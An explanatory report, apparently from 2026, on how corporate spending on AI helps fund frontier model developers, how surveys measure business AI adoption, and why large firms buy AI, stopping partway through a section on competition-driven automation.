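# Corporate Demand for AI and Investment in Frontier Models

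## How a company's AI bill helps pay for a frontier model

Corporate demand for artificial intelligence means the AI services that businesses buy, or that others expect them to buy, excluding purchases by individual consumers. This demand helps fund frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, they include the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The companies that train these models, known as developers, spend billions of dollars a year on research and training, and business customers are a large part of how they justify that spending to investors.

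Some people who worry about AI safety also conclude that an insurer that buys a claims-handling tool is helping, in a small way, to speed up a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe. They reason that firms' spending pays for ever more capable models and that developers race each other for that spending. There are several steps between the purchase and that conclusion, and the easiest way to see them is to trace where the insurer's money goes.

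### What the customer buys

Allianz, a German insurer active in almost 70 countries, announced a partnership with Anthropic in January 2026. Under the partnership, thousands of Allianz programmers use Claude Code, a tool that reads a company's program files, writes and changes code, and tests the result. The two firms are also building agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps) to take in documents and process motor and health claims. Allianz employees take over sensitive or very complex cases.

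Suppose a driver sends in a garage's invoice and a police report. The insurer's system passes both to the model with instructions to extract the dates and amounts and check them against the policy, and the model returns an answer. Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference. Training is the earlier process of producing the model, in which the developer passes large amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Both use compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Each new claim adds a little to the cost of inference, but a training run costs the same whether one insurer uses the model or ten thousand do. The more customers a developer has, the less each one needs to contribute to the cost of training.

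Developers measure inference in tokens, which are small units of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. A page of English prose is several hundred tokens. The claim above might use a few thousand and cost cents. Coding tools use far more because the model rereads files, tries a change, looks at the failed test and tries again, and each round uses more tokens.

A firm can pay for AI through a subscription, which charges a fixed monthly fee per employee regardless of use, or through pay-per-use, which charges for the tokens it uses. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) attributes roughly 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 to business customers on usage-based fees. Revenue from usage can grow very fast without new contracts, but it can shrink just as easily because many of these customers can cut back or leave with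 little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to firms that accept multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

### Where the money goes

The insurer can pay the developer directly or buy the same model through a cloud company, typically one that already stores its data and bills it monthly. The cloud company keeps a share of the payment and passes the rest to the developer. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the companies whose cloud platforms offer both Claude and GPT models.

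Sales through cloud companies make published revenue figures hard to compare. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of expense, while OpenAI, on certain sales of this kind, would record $80 of revenue and no expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). In both cases, the developer keeps $80.

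What does the developer then spend it on? The research group Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's costs for 2025 from press reports, and its figures translate readily into a single payment. For every $100 that customers paid that year:

- about $60 went on inference, that is, on serving those customers;
- about $91 went on compute for research and training;
- about $64 went on staff and everything else.

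Anthropic therefore spent about $215 for every $100 of revenue, and investors supplied the difference. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on second-hand reports of the company's year-end projections, but the rough proportions are clear. In 2025 the insurer's payment covered the cost of processing its claims and left $40, which would have paid for less than half of the research and training compute even if Anthropic had spent it on nothing else.

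A year later, in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $58 per $100 of revenue on all compute and infrastructure, for both customers and research, according to figures that the research firm Sacra took from the company's accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported a small operating loss on revenue of $17.0 billion, which works out at total costs of about $103 per $100 of revenue. The figures for the two years come from different kinds of accounts, so only the direction of change is reliable. Customers' payments rose from less than half of Anthropic's costs to nearly all of them.

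Most of the money a developer spends on compute passes to the companies that own the data centres, and from them to the makers of chips, such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. The cloud giants (Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta) build most of the large data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected their capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, at $770 billion for 2026. Not all of that sum is spending on frontier models. Epoch AI has also concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, who use their share to serve customers as well as train models.

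Tracing a payment this way shows how corporate spending can finance training, but not whether it changes how much training happens. That depends on what developers and investors would have done without the spending, which accounts do not show. The developer does not earmark the insurer's $40 for training, and if the insurer had never signed, investors might have put in $40 more and the same model might have appeared on the same day.

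### Revenue, expectations and investors' money

Discussions of AI finance regularly run together three sums that have little in common except the dollar sign.

Present revenue is what a developer has earned for services it has already delivered, like Anthropic's $17.0 billion for July to September 2026. Developers and journalists often quote run-rate revenue instead, which is recent revenue multiplied up to a yearly figure. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, then adds the two, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews and relayed in Willison (2026). If an insurer spends $1 million in October on a one-off pay-per-use job, such as reading its archive of old claims, the job adds $1 million to revenue and $13 million to the run-rate. When a business is growing this quickly, the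 run-rate is a fair guide to its current pace, and often a better one than last year's accounts. Anthropic's run-rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), though customers had not paid it that amount.

Expected revenue is money that a developer thinks customers will pay later. Contracts back a small part of it. Kahn put Anthropic's contracted but undelivered sales at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, and the rest is forecast. Developers rely on expected revenue when they enter into purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future compute before they know the demand for it. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion by November, with about half due by the end of 2030. The company told prospective shareholders that it "must grow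 our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet such obligations. These contracts run for years, even though a customer such as the insurer may leave at short notice.

Shareholders and lenders invest because they believe the forecast. When Anthropic (2026) first sold shares to the public in November, it received about $91.6 billion before fees. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought a further $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price. All seven make chips or memory, run clouds, or do both, and several supply Anthropic's computing, so part of what they invested may come back to them as orders. There is nothing improper in a supplier backing its customer, but the supplier has its own reason to want the data centres full, so its investment is weak evidence of what insurers will pay for claims handling.

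A company can also raise money without spending it right away. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of Anthropic's prospectus by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), counted $141 billion raised before the public sale and $131 billion still on hand.

The three sums influence one another. Strong present revenue makes a forecast more believable, which attracts investors. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, that revenue and the investment it attracts pay for more compute, and more compute produces better AI. These links make it more important to keep the sums separate when asking what effect corporate demand has. A training run paid for out of last month's sales depends on existing customers, while one paid for by selling shares depends on investors' beliefs about customers, which may be too optimistic or too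 pessimistic for years.

### The argument in six premises

The worry about the insurer's invoice depends on six premises, and any one of them could be false even if the other five are true.

1. **Large firms are under pressure to deploy AI.** The pressure might come from boards, shareholders or competitors. If there turned out to be none, and firms bought AI calmly because it was useful, the revenue would arrive all the same. In the opposite case, a firm under heavy pressure may announce a great deal and use very little.

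2. **Using it creates value.** For an insurer this would mean claims settled sooner, fewer mistakes, or programmers who finish more work. Firms that buy mainly because their rivals are buying can keep revenue high for a while without any such gain, though presumably not through many contract renewals.

3. **Developers capture enough of the value as revenue.** Value capture is the share of the benefit created by AI that its developer receives as revenue. AI could save insurers a fortune and still pay for little training if competition pushed the price of tokens down to the cost of inference. The insurers, or their policyholders, would then keep the savings.

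4. **Present and expected revenue raises training budgets.** A training budget is what a developer spends on research and training for new models, leaving out the cost of serving customers. Revenue need not increase it. Investors or a rich parent company might pay for the same research for reasons of their own, and when compute is scarce, chips that are busy answering insurers' requests are not training anything.

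5. **Rivalry for the revenue speeds development.** A large budget does not by itself settle the pace, since a developer without competitors could take the same money and go slowly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to automate the improvement of AI. If that is how managers see their position, rivalry does affect the pace. But developers might also hurry for prestige, out of scientific ambition or for fear of a foreign competitor, and all of these would survive a collapse in sales.

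6. **Speed comes at a cost to safety practice.** Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce harm from its models: testing, safeguards, delay, restricted release and safety research. Less time before a release leaves less time for testing, other things being equal. Other things may not be equal, because a richer developer can hire more testers, and some customers pay for caution. Allianz, for one, is working with Anthropic on systems that log every decision along with the reasons and data behind it.

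The first three premises may well be easier to establish than the last three, because they concern markets, which can be studied through surveys, accounts and prices. The last three concern decisions inside a handful of companies, and much of the evidence comes from those companies or from people who have left them.

All six premises are also matters of degree, so the argument can be misleading even if every premise is true. Suppose, for illustration, that corporate spending on AI rises by 10%, training budgets rise by 4% as a result, the next model arrives two weeks earlier, and its developer drops one minor test to meet the date. Every premise would be true, but the harm might be slight. If the effect at each step were larger, the same six premises would describe something much more serious.

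## How many firms use AI, and what counts as use

Allianz would count as an AI user under any definition, but many firms are harder to classify. A builder's bookkeeping software may now draft payment reminders, or two trainees at a law firm may consult a free chatbot that the partners have never discussed. Either firm might answer yes or no if asked in a survey whether it uses AI. Estimates of adoption, meaning firms' use of AI, therefore vary widely. For the United States at the end of 2025, one survey found that 18% of firms used AI, and another found that firms using AI employed 78% of the workforce.

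Both figures appear in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note that compares a Census Bureau survey of businesses, a survey of individual workers and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports the Census result with each firm weighted by its number of employees. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds a figure based on payments businesses make with Ramp's corporate cards and software.

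| Who supplies the data | What counts as use | Share of what | Result, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses with employees (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Firms | 18% |
| The same businesses, weighted by staff | The same | Employees, through their firms | 32% |
| 5,000 to 6,000 individuals (Real-Time Population Survey) | Generative AI for their own job | Workers | 41% |
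| Ramp's customers | A payment for an AI product or service | Ramp's customers | 46.6% |
| 1,032 executives (Atlanta Fed) | Any of seven technologies, including robotics | Employees, through their firms | 78% |

### One set of facts, four rates

Suppose ten firms have 400 employees in total. Nine have 10 employees each, and the tenth has 310. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI.

Two of the ten firms use AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 20%, which is the chance that a firm picked at random uses AI. Those two firms employ 320 of the 400 people, so the employment-weighted rate is 80%, which is the chance that a worker picked at random has an employer that uses AI.

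The 80% is easily mistaken for the share of workers who use AI, which could be much lower. Suppose 150 people at the large firm use it, 6 at the small adopter, and one at each of the other eight firms, who consults a free chatbot without telling the owner. That is 164 people, or 41% of the workforce. If a card company had four of the ten firms as customers, including the two that pay for AI, its index would be 50%.

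The real American economy is similarly lopsided. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ about 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

### What weighting leaves unexplained

The figures from Bonney and colleagues suggest that weighting explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. They get only 32% even when they give large firms their full weight, so weighting alone accounts for 14 of the 60 points. Allen thinks that differences in samples and in the unit of analysis are probably the biggest cause.

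Part of the remaining difference comes from how the survey question defined AI. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including autonomous vehicles, robotics and data processing with machine learning, and counted a firm as an AI user if it used any of them. When Allen counts only large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, the rate drops from 78% to 54%. The lower rate is more relevant to demand for frontier models, because their developers earn no revenue from a firm's welding robots.

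The results also depend on who answers, since an executive may know about projects that the person filling in the Census form does not. About 10% to 11% of Census respondents answered that they did not know, but excluding them would raise the 18% only to about 20%. Allen also suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to report AI use, which would raise the executive survey's estimate by an amount nobody has measured.

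Workers' answers suggest that the Census survey undercounts AI use. In the household survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, yet only 32% of employees work at firms that reported using AI at all. If everyone meant the same thing by use, the second share could not be lower than the first. Household surveys also include people outside the business sector, such as government staff, which may explain some of the difference. But Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. When the Census Bureau asked separately about workers' tasks, 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment, reported some use.

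### The Census question and its changes

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best source for the share of American firms that use AI. The Bureau samples 1.2 million businesses, split into rotating groups of about 200,000, and contacts each firm every twelve weeks. Around 20,000 firms replied in each two-week round at the end of 2025.

From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms said yes at the start and about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau's own interviews, which Ramp quotes, showed problems with the phrase. Some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing anything. Others said no but turned out to be using AI for hiring or accounting.

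In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose to about 18%. Most of that jump must come from the new question, since adoption grew far more slowly before and after the change. Allen's breakdown by industry fits this explanation. Between the old series and the new one, the rate rose by 159% for manufacturers, compared with 47% for professional services. Manufacturers had presumably taken "producing goods" to mean the factory floor and left out AI used in the office.

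Figures from before and after the change aren't comparable, so any chart that runs straight from 4% in 2023 to 25% in 2026 exaggerates the growth. According to Ramp, one Census economist opposed the change because of this break in the data. It was probably still worth making, because an insurer's claims department or a factory's accounts office can spend a lot on AI.

Under the broader wording, adoption rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to the full series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The question changed again on October 19, when the Census Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with different examples and a note that the earlier name was AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces the new text to an executive order. The next two results were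 24.2% and, for the two weeks to November 1, 25.0%. So far the new name seems to have made little difference, as the small dip is within the usual movement from one round to the next.

### Payments instead of answers

Ramp avoids the problem of wording by looking at what firms buy. It counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays for an AI product or service. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 56.8% of Ramp's customers were adopters in October 2026.

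A payment is firmer evidence than a recollection, but the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, and it includes subscriptions that nobody uses. The sample is a larger problem. FRED Blog, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs, describes the index as showing that more than half of all businesses pay for AI. The index covers more than 85,000 American businesses, but they are all Ramp customers, not a random sample. Only a quarter of American firms tell the Census Bureau that they use AI, so it is hard to believe that over half pay for it. Ramp's customers are probably keener on AI than the average firm.

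Surveys of managers can produce even higher figures. The consultancy McKinsey found in mid-2026 that nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). It is therefore a poor guide to firms in general, though a reasonable one to large companies whose managers respond to McKinsey surveys.

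European statistical offices usually leave out the smallest businesses. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from Germany's federal statistical office, put adoption at 37% of firms with at least 10 employees, up from 26% in 2025. The size cut-off cannot explain the gap with the American 25%, because American firms with 10 to 49 employees report rates of 22% to 24%. The German survey question may capture more kinds of use, or German firms may in fact be more likely to use AI. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reported a still higher rate of 55%, up 17 percentage points in a year.

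### Which firms use it

In every source, the largest firms are the most likely to use AI. In Willison's averages of the Census data to early October 2026, the rate was 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% among those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% among those with 50 to 99. Size made little difference below 50 employees, and firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use AI (23.3%) than those with five to nine (21.1%). In Finland, 83% of enterprises with at least 100 employees used AI.

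The gap between large and small firms has also widened. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use grew among firms with 20 or more employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Some of the gap simply reflects firm size, as Allen notes. A company with 5,000 employees is more likely than a bakery to have at least one use of AI, even if that use matters little to the business.

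Industry makes at least as much difference as firm size. In the spring of 2026 the Census rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Rates are higher still when size and industry combine. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% around the turn of the year among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Insurers of Allianz's size are in this group, where AI use is most common.

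### From any use to heavy use

In all these rates, a firm that sends one prompt a fortnight counts the same as a firm that runs its claims department on Claude. Measures of depth show more modest use. Among the firms that used AI in the Census supplement, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Bureau's list, most often sales and marketing. In the household survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and reported that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week.

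AI developers can measure depth of use because their systems record it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that a company buys and manages centrally for its staff. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI, which paid the other two, who teach at business schools, as contractors. The study would have been hard to do without OpenAI's data, but the company has an interest in showing that use is growing.

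The study followed organisations that signed up between January 2024 and March 2026, week by week from the date of adoption, and used separate samples for separate questions. The analysis of who uses the product covered 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations with usable job titles, all from the 26th week after each organisation signed up. Software sorted a smaller set of messages by type of task, and no researcher read them. The analysis of which companies adopt the product matched a random sample of customer accounts to the financial records of American public companies.

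The public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were much bigger than those that did not. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024 and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt. Adopters also had higher revenue per employee and had spent more in earlier years on research and on running the organisation, though these correlations do not establish that such spending causes adoption. Some companies counted as non-adopters may use AI from another provider, such as Anthropic. If many large non-adopters do, the true size gap between users and non-users of AI is wider than the study's figures suggest.

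Larger companies were more likely to sign up but used the product less per employee. In the employment-weighted rates above, a company with 50,000 employees counts a hundred times as much as one with 500, which overstates its importance as a customer if its employees use AI less.

Use spread well beyond technical staff. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical workers made up about 11% of weekly users, and executives 9%. Among users, the most junior employees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

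The study found that the total number of tokens ChatGPT Enterprise generated for customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had signed up by June 2025, it rose about fourfold. If the June total is 1, existing customers went from 1 to 4 and later customers added another 3, so about half of the growth came from firms that were already customers. An adoption rate would have missed that half, because those firms counted as adopters at both the start and the end.

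Use also accelerated among old and new customers at the same time, in early 2026. If firms just needed a set number of months to learn the tool, use would have accelerated at different times for firms that signed up in different quarters. A common cause, such as better models or new features, is more likely.

### Which measure predicts spending on frontier models

Adoption rates are a poor guide to AI revenue because so few firms account for most of the spending. According to Kharazian, 1% of the businesses that use Ramp account for 80% of what its customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, the median firm in the top 1% of spenders paid about $10,200 per employee per month for AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. If the top 1% raised their spending by 10%, the two companies' revenue from Ramp's customers would rise by 8%, compared with 2% if the other 99% did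 the same.

Adoption and spending can move in opposite directions. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp, 2026) reported that adoption among Ramp's customers was still rising in August 2026, but median spending per employee in the top 1% fell by 9.7%. Some of that drop may have been because engineers were on holiday, and figures for such a small group fluctuate and get revised.

Token counts reflect spending more closely but leave out price. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in one month in the autumn, so a firm could use a quarter more tokens and pay slightly less. Firms also mix expensive models with cheap ones. In September, frontier families such as Claude Opus and GPT Sol accounted for a little under half of the tokens Ramp tracked but about two thirds of the spending.

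The best single indicator is therefore what the heaviest spenders pay per employee for frontier models. The split of spending by department is also useful to track. Engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify in October, and customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. If support teams settle on cheaper models, as Kharazian expects, AI could spread to many more employees while adding fairly little to spending on the most capable models.

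This indicator is too new to test as a forecast, so the case for it rests on arithmetic. Its coverage is also incomplete. Ramp's top 1% consists largely of venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, and a large insurer that buys Claude through its cloud provider may not appear in the index at all. The developers' own records would be a better guide to such customers, especially records of how much firms that signed up a year ago are paying now.

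## Why large firms buy AI

Large firms' reasons for buying AI affect how long their spending will last. Spending per employee at the heaviest spenders is a good guide to AI revenue, but it does not explain those reasons. An insurer that signs a contract with Anthropic, for example, may have any of four motives, or several at once.

A large firm may buy AI because it expects lower costs or higher sales. It may fear that a rival will adopt AI first and take its customers. Its managers may be responding to pressure from the board, investors or the share price. Or it may want to learn to use AI now so that it can make good use of better models later, a benefit that economists call option value. The purchase looks the same in all four cases, so identifying the reason requires evidence about how the firm behaves.

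| Motive | What the firm would do | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| A saving or a gain in sales | Buy even without competitors, and spend most where trials go well | Trials that show no gain |
| Fear of a rival | Spend more on hearing that competitors have adopted AI | Competitors cutting back |
| Pressure from boards and investors | Announce a great deal, and buy more licences than staff use | Investors losing interest in AI |
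| Learning for later | Run many small trials and accept losses on most of them | A belief that models will not improve much |

### Two firms and one supplier

Suppose two insurers each earn 10 a year without AI. AI costs 2. If only one of them adopts it, that firm settles claims faster and takes 4 from its rival, so it ends up with 12 and the rival with 6. If both adopt, neither gains customers from the other, both pay the 2, and each earns 8. One firm's earnings are therefore:

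| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not adopt | 10 | 6 |
| Firm adopts | 12 | 8 |

The firm earns 2 more by adopting AI whether or not its rival does, so it adopts. The rival reasons the same way. Each ends up with 8 instead of the 10 it would have earned if neither adopted, and the AI supplier collects 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that AI also saves each adopter 3. If both insurers adopt, each earns 11, up from 10 before. The supplier still collects 4, so it could not tell from its own accounts whether AI saved the insurers anything. Strong demand therefore does not prove that AI creates value for its buyers. The two insurers gain as a pair only if the saving exceeds the price of 2, but each has reason to buy even if AI saves nothing. The example counts only the firms' earnings, and policyholders may still benefit from faster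 claims.

A small change to the example makes a firm's best choice depend on its rival's. Suppose a firm without AI still loses 4 when its rival adopts, but the adopter gains only 1 because the rest of the lost customers go elsewhere. If AI saves no money, a sole adopter now earns 9 instead of 10, so neither firm wants to go first. Each would still follow the other, because it earns 8 if both adopt and 6 if only its rival does. News that a rival has bought AI is then enough to make a firm buy it too. If each firm came to expect the other to cancel, both could cancel and return to earning 10. A developer should worry more about this kind of demand because it could disappear quickly.

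### What executives say about their reasons

Most surveys about fear of falling behind come from companies that sell AI or advice about it. IBM (2025), which sells AI software and consulting, surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries with the research firm Oxford Economics between February and April 2025. Of those executives, 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drives investment in "some technologies" before they clearly understand the value. That wording covers more than AI and doesn't specify how much of the budget goes to such investments.

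Only 37% of the same executives thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology, and 65% said their organisations were prioritising uses of AI based on return on investment. At least 29% must therefore have reported both that fear and a focus on return on investment.

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that chief executives worry both about investing too little in AI and about investing too much or choosing the wrong supplier. *CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on* (Davison, 2026) reports a study by Cisco, which sells networking equipment for AI. In it, 67% of chief executives worried that they were underinvesting in AI, up from 57% a year earlier, and 64% saw adoption as mandatory for a modern business. The other survey was a Harris Poll of 900 chief executives for Dataiku, which sells AI software. TechRadar's *CEOs are staking their jobs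 on AI* reports that 56% of them said competitors had stronger AI strategies. Malaysian Business reports from the same poll that 65% worried more about over-investing or committing to the wrong supplier than about moving too slowly. This is compatible with the Cisco result, because the Dataiku poll measured which worry was greater, and an executive can have both.

Finance chiefs rate production efficiency and better decision-making as stronger motives for investing in AI than cutting labour costs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through a regular survey that Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks run. No AI seller organised the survey. Respondents at firms that had invested in AI rated nine motives from 0 (not a motive) to 4 (extremely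 important). Production efficiency scored highest at 2.9, followed by better decision-making and labour productivity at 2.7 each. Cutting labour costs scored 2.0 overall and 2.3 among firms with at least 500 employees.

Albany CEO's *42% of CFOs Plan to Increase AI Investment by Over 30%* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain found finance chiefs' top objective was "cost cutting and efficiency gains". This result differs less from the Duke result than it first appears to, because Bain combined two motives that Baslandze and colleagues separated.

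The nine motives in the Duke results do not include rivals, boards or shareholders, so a finance chief who bought AI out of fear had no obvious way to report it. IBM and Cisco asked about fear and found that it was common. None of these results ranks fear against expected savings on the same scale, so they do not show which motive is stronger. Executives may also prefer to attribute a purchase to efficiency rather than anxiety.

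Firms may sincerely buy AI for a gain that does not arrive. Business Today (2026) reports that only 10% of the 2,000 chief executives in IBM's 2026 survey said that advanced AI was primarily driving growth. Two years earlier, 49% had expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026. Still, Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 nearly four in five chief executives told the advisory firm KPMG that AI would remain a top investment priority for the next three years. Some may now hope for productivity rather than growth, and others may have had different motives all along.

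### Boards, investors and the share price

According to Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026), 72% of American chief executives in the 2026 Harris Poll said their boards were pressing them for measurable results from AI, up from 61% in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that 74% of the 500 chief executives polled in Europe and the United States in 2025 said they could lose their jobs within two years if they did not deliver measurable gains from AI. Dataiku has an obvious interest in these answers. Pressure for results could also lead a chief executive to cancel a weak project as easily as to start a new one.

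Directors describe a more moderate level of attention to AI. Corporate Board Member's *2026 WDT Report* (2026), produced with the board-software company Diligent, found that AI ranked above mergers on board agendas and that technology adoption was the top priority for capital. The sample was just over 200 directors of public companies (Corporate Board Member, *New Research*). But the consultancy Protiviti found that only 26% of boards discuss AI at every meeting (*Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, 2026).

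Investors seem to want quick results from AI. The advisory firm Teneo found that 53% of investors expected new AI projects to pay off within six months, while 84% of chief executives at large companies expected them to take longer, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *CEOs to double down on AI spending in 2026*. CIO Dive notes that companies may fall behind bolder rivals if they invest too little, but may miss earnings targets and anger shareholders if they invest too much.

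It is harder to establish whether the stock market rewards firms for buying AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) groups shares by their exposure to AI, measured by how closely their recent returns moved with an AI factor after accounting for the overall market. The most exposed shares earned higher returns, especially around the release of major AI models. But a firm's shares can have this exposure even if the firm has bought no AI, so the finding does not show that an insurer would raise its share price by signing a contract with Anthropic.

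The AI startup Blue Bridge studied 275 annual reports and found that companies with detailed AI plans had better share performance than companies with vague plans or none, according to CFO Dive. This may be because successful companies have more money for AI and more to write about. Disclosures are also an unreliable guide to what companies buy. *Caught up in the AI rat race* notes that the American securities regulator has warned companies against "AI washing", or overstating their AI investments. If investors reward companies for describing AI plans, a company can satisfy them while paying AI developers little.

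### Orders to use AI

Some chief executives have passed the pressure on to their staff. Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in an April 2025 memo that using AI was a "baseline expectation". Teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI could not do the work. In September 2025, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote that AI generated about 40% of the company's daily code and that he wanted the share to pass 50% by October.

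AI mandates from chief executives appear to be common. In a 2026 IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, 80% reported having them. Only 11% felt fully ready for the number of AI agents they expected to deploy within a year.

Colleagues may influence whether engineers try AI tools more than orders from management do. Three Microsoft researchers tracked the company's engineers after it introduced coding agents to tens of thousands of them in early 2026. LeadDev reports that the best predictor of whether an engineer tried the tools was whether the people nearby already used them. If more than a quarter of an engineer's wider peer group did, the odds of trying the main tool rose by 216%, which would raise a 20% chance to about 44%. Some of this correlation may reflect similar work rather than imitation, since engineers in the same part of a company often need the same tools. Continued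 use depended on how well the tool fitted the engineer's work.

The researchers also warned that when a company turns adoption into a target, staff start to manage how they appear. This makes token counts less reliable as evidence of value, because pointless tasks that an engineer gives an agent to reach a quota add to the AI developer's revenue just as useful tasks do.

### Do firms copy their rivals?

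Rivals in the same industry might buy AI at the same time simply because it suits them all, so the best evidence comes from an experiment. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran one with 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025 (*Innovation without borders?*). They used a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission, so no AI seller was involved.

Each firm first guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The researchers then gave a random half of the firms the true figures and asked every firm how much of its investment over the next twelve months would go to AI.

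Firms underestimated their domestic competitors' adoption by 14 percentage points on average. Those that received the true figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. Baumann and colleagues estimate that when a firm comes to believe that one percentage point more of its domestic competitors invest in AI, it raises its own planned share by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect.

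In the original two-firm game, this information would not have changed a firm's decision, since adopting was best whatever its rival did. The result fits the second version better, but it could also arise without fear of rivals, because a firm may take its competitors' investment as a sign that AI works. Baumann and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing markets. A monopolist could learn from other firms but would have no competitor to fear, so fear should matter more where competition is stronger. The effect was larger in less concentrated domestic markets, though the researchers consider this evidence only suggestive.

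The experiment measured plans, which firms do not always carry out. In an earlier experiment, *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave Italian firms similar information about their competitors' technology. About 3,000 firms took part through a Bank of Italy survey, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*. The information made firms plan to use more robots but had no significant effect on their plans for AI, although Cullen and colleagues could not rule out a modest one. Fear of rivals probably adds to corporate demand for AI, but these experiments do not show that it accounts for most of that demand.

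### When competition leads firms to automate too much

In the two-firm game, a firm that buys AI takes customers from its rival. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models another way that purchases that make sense for each firm can hurt firms as a group. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, which reduces sales across the sector, and most of that loss falls on other firms.

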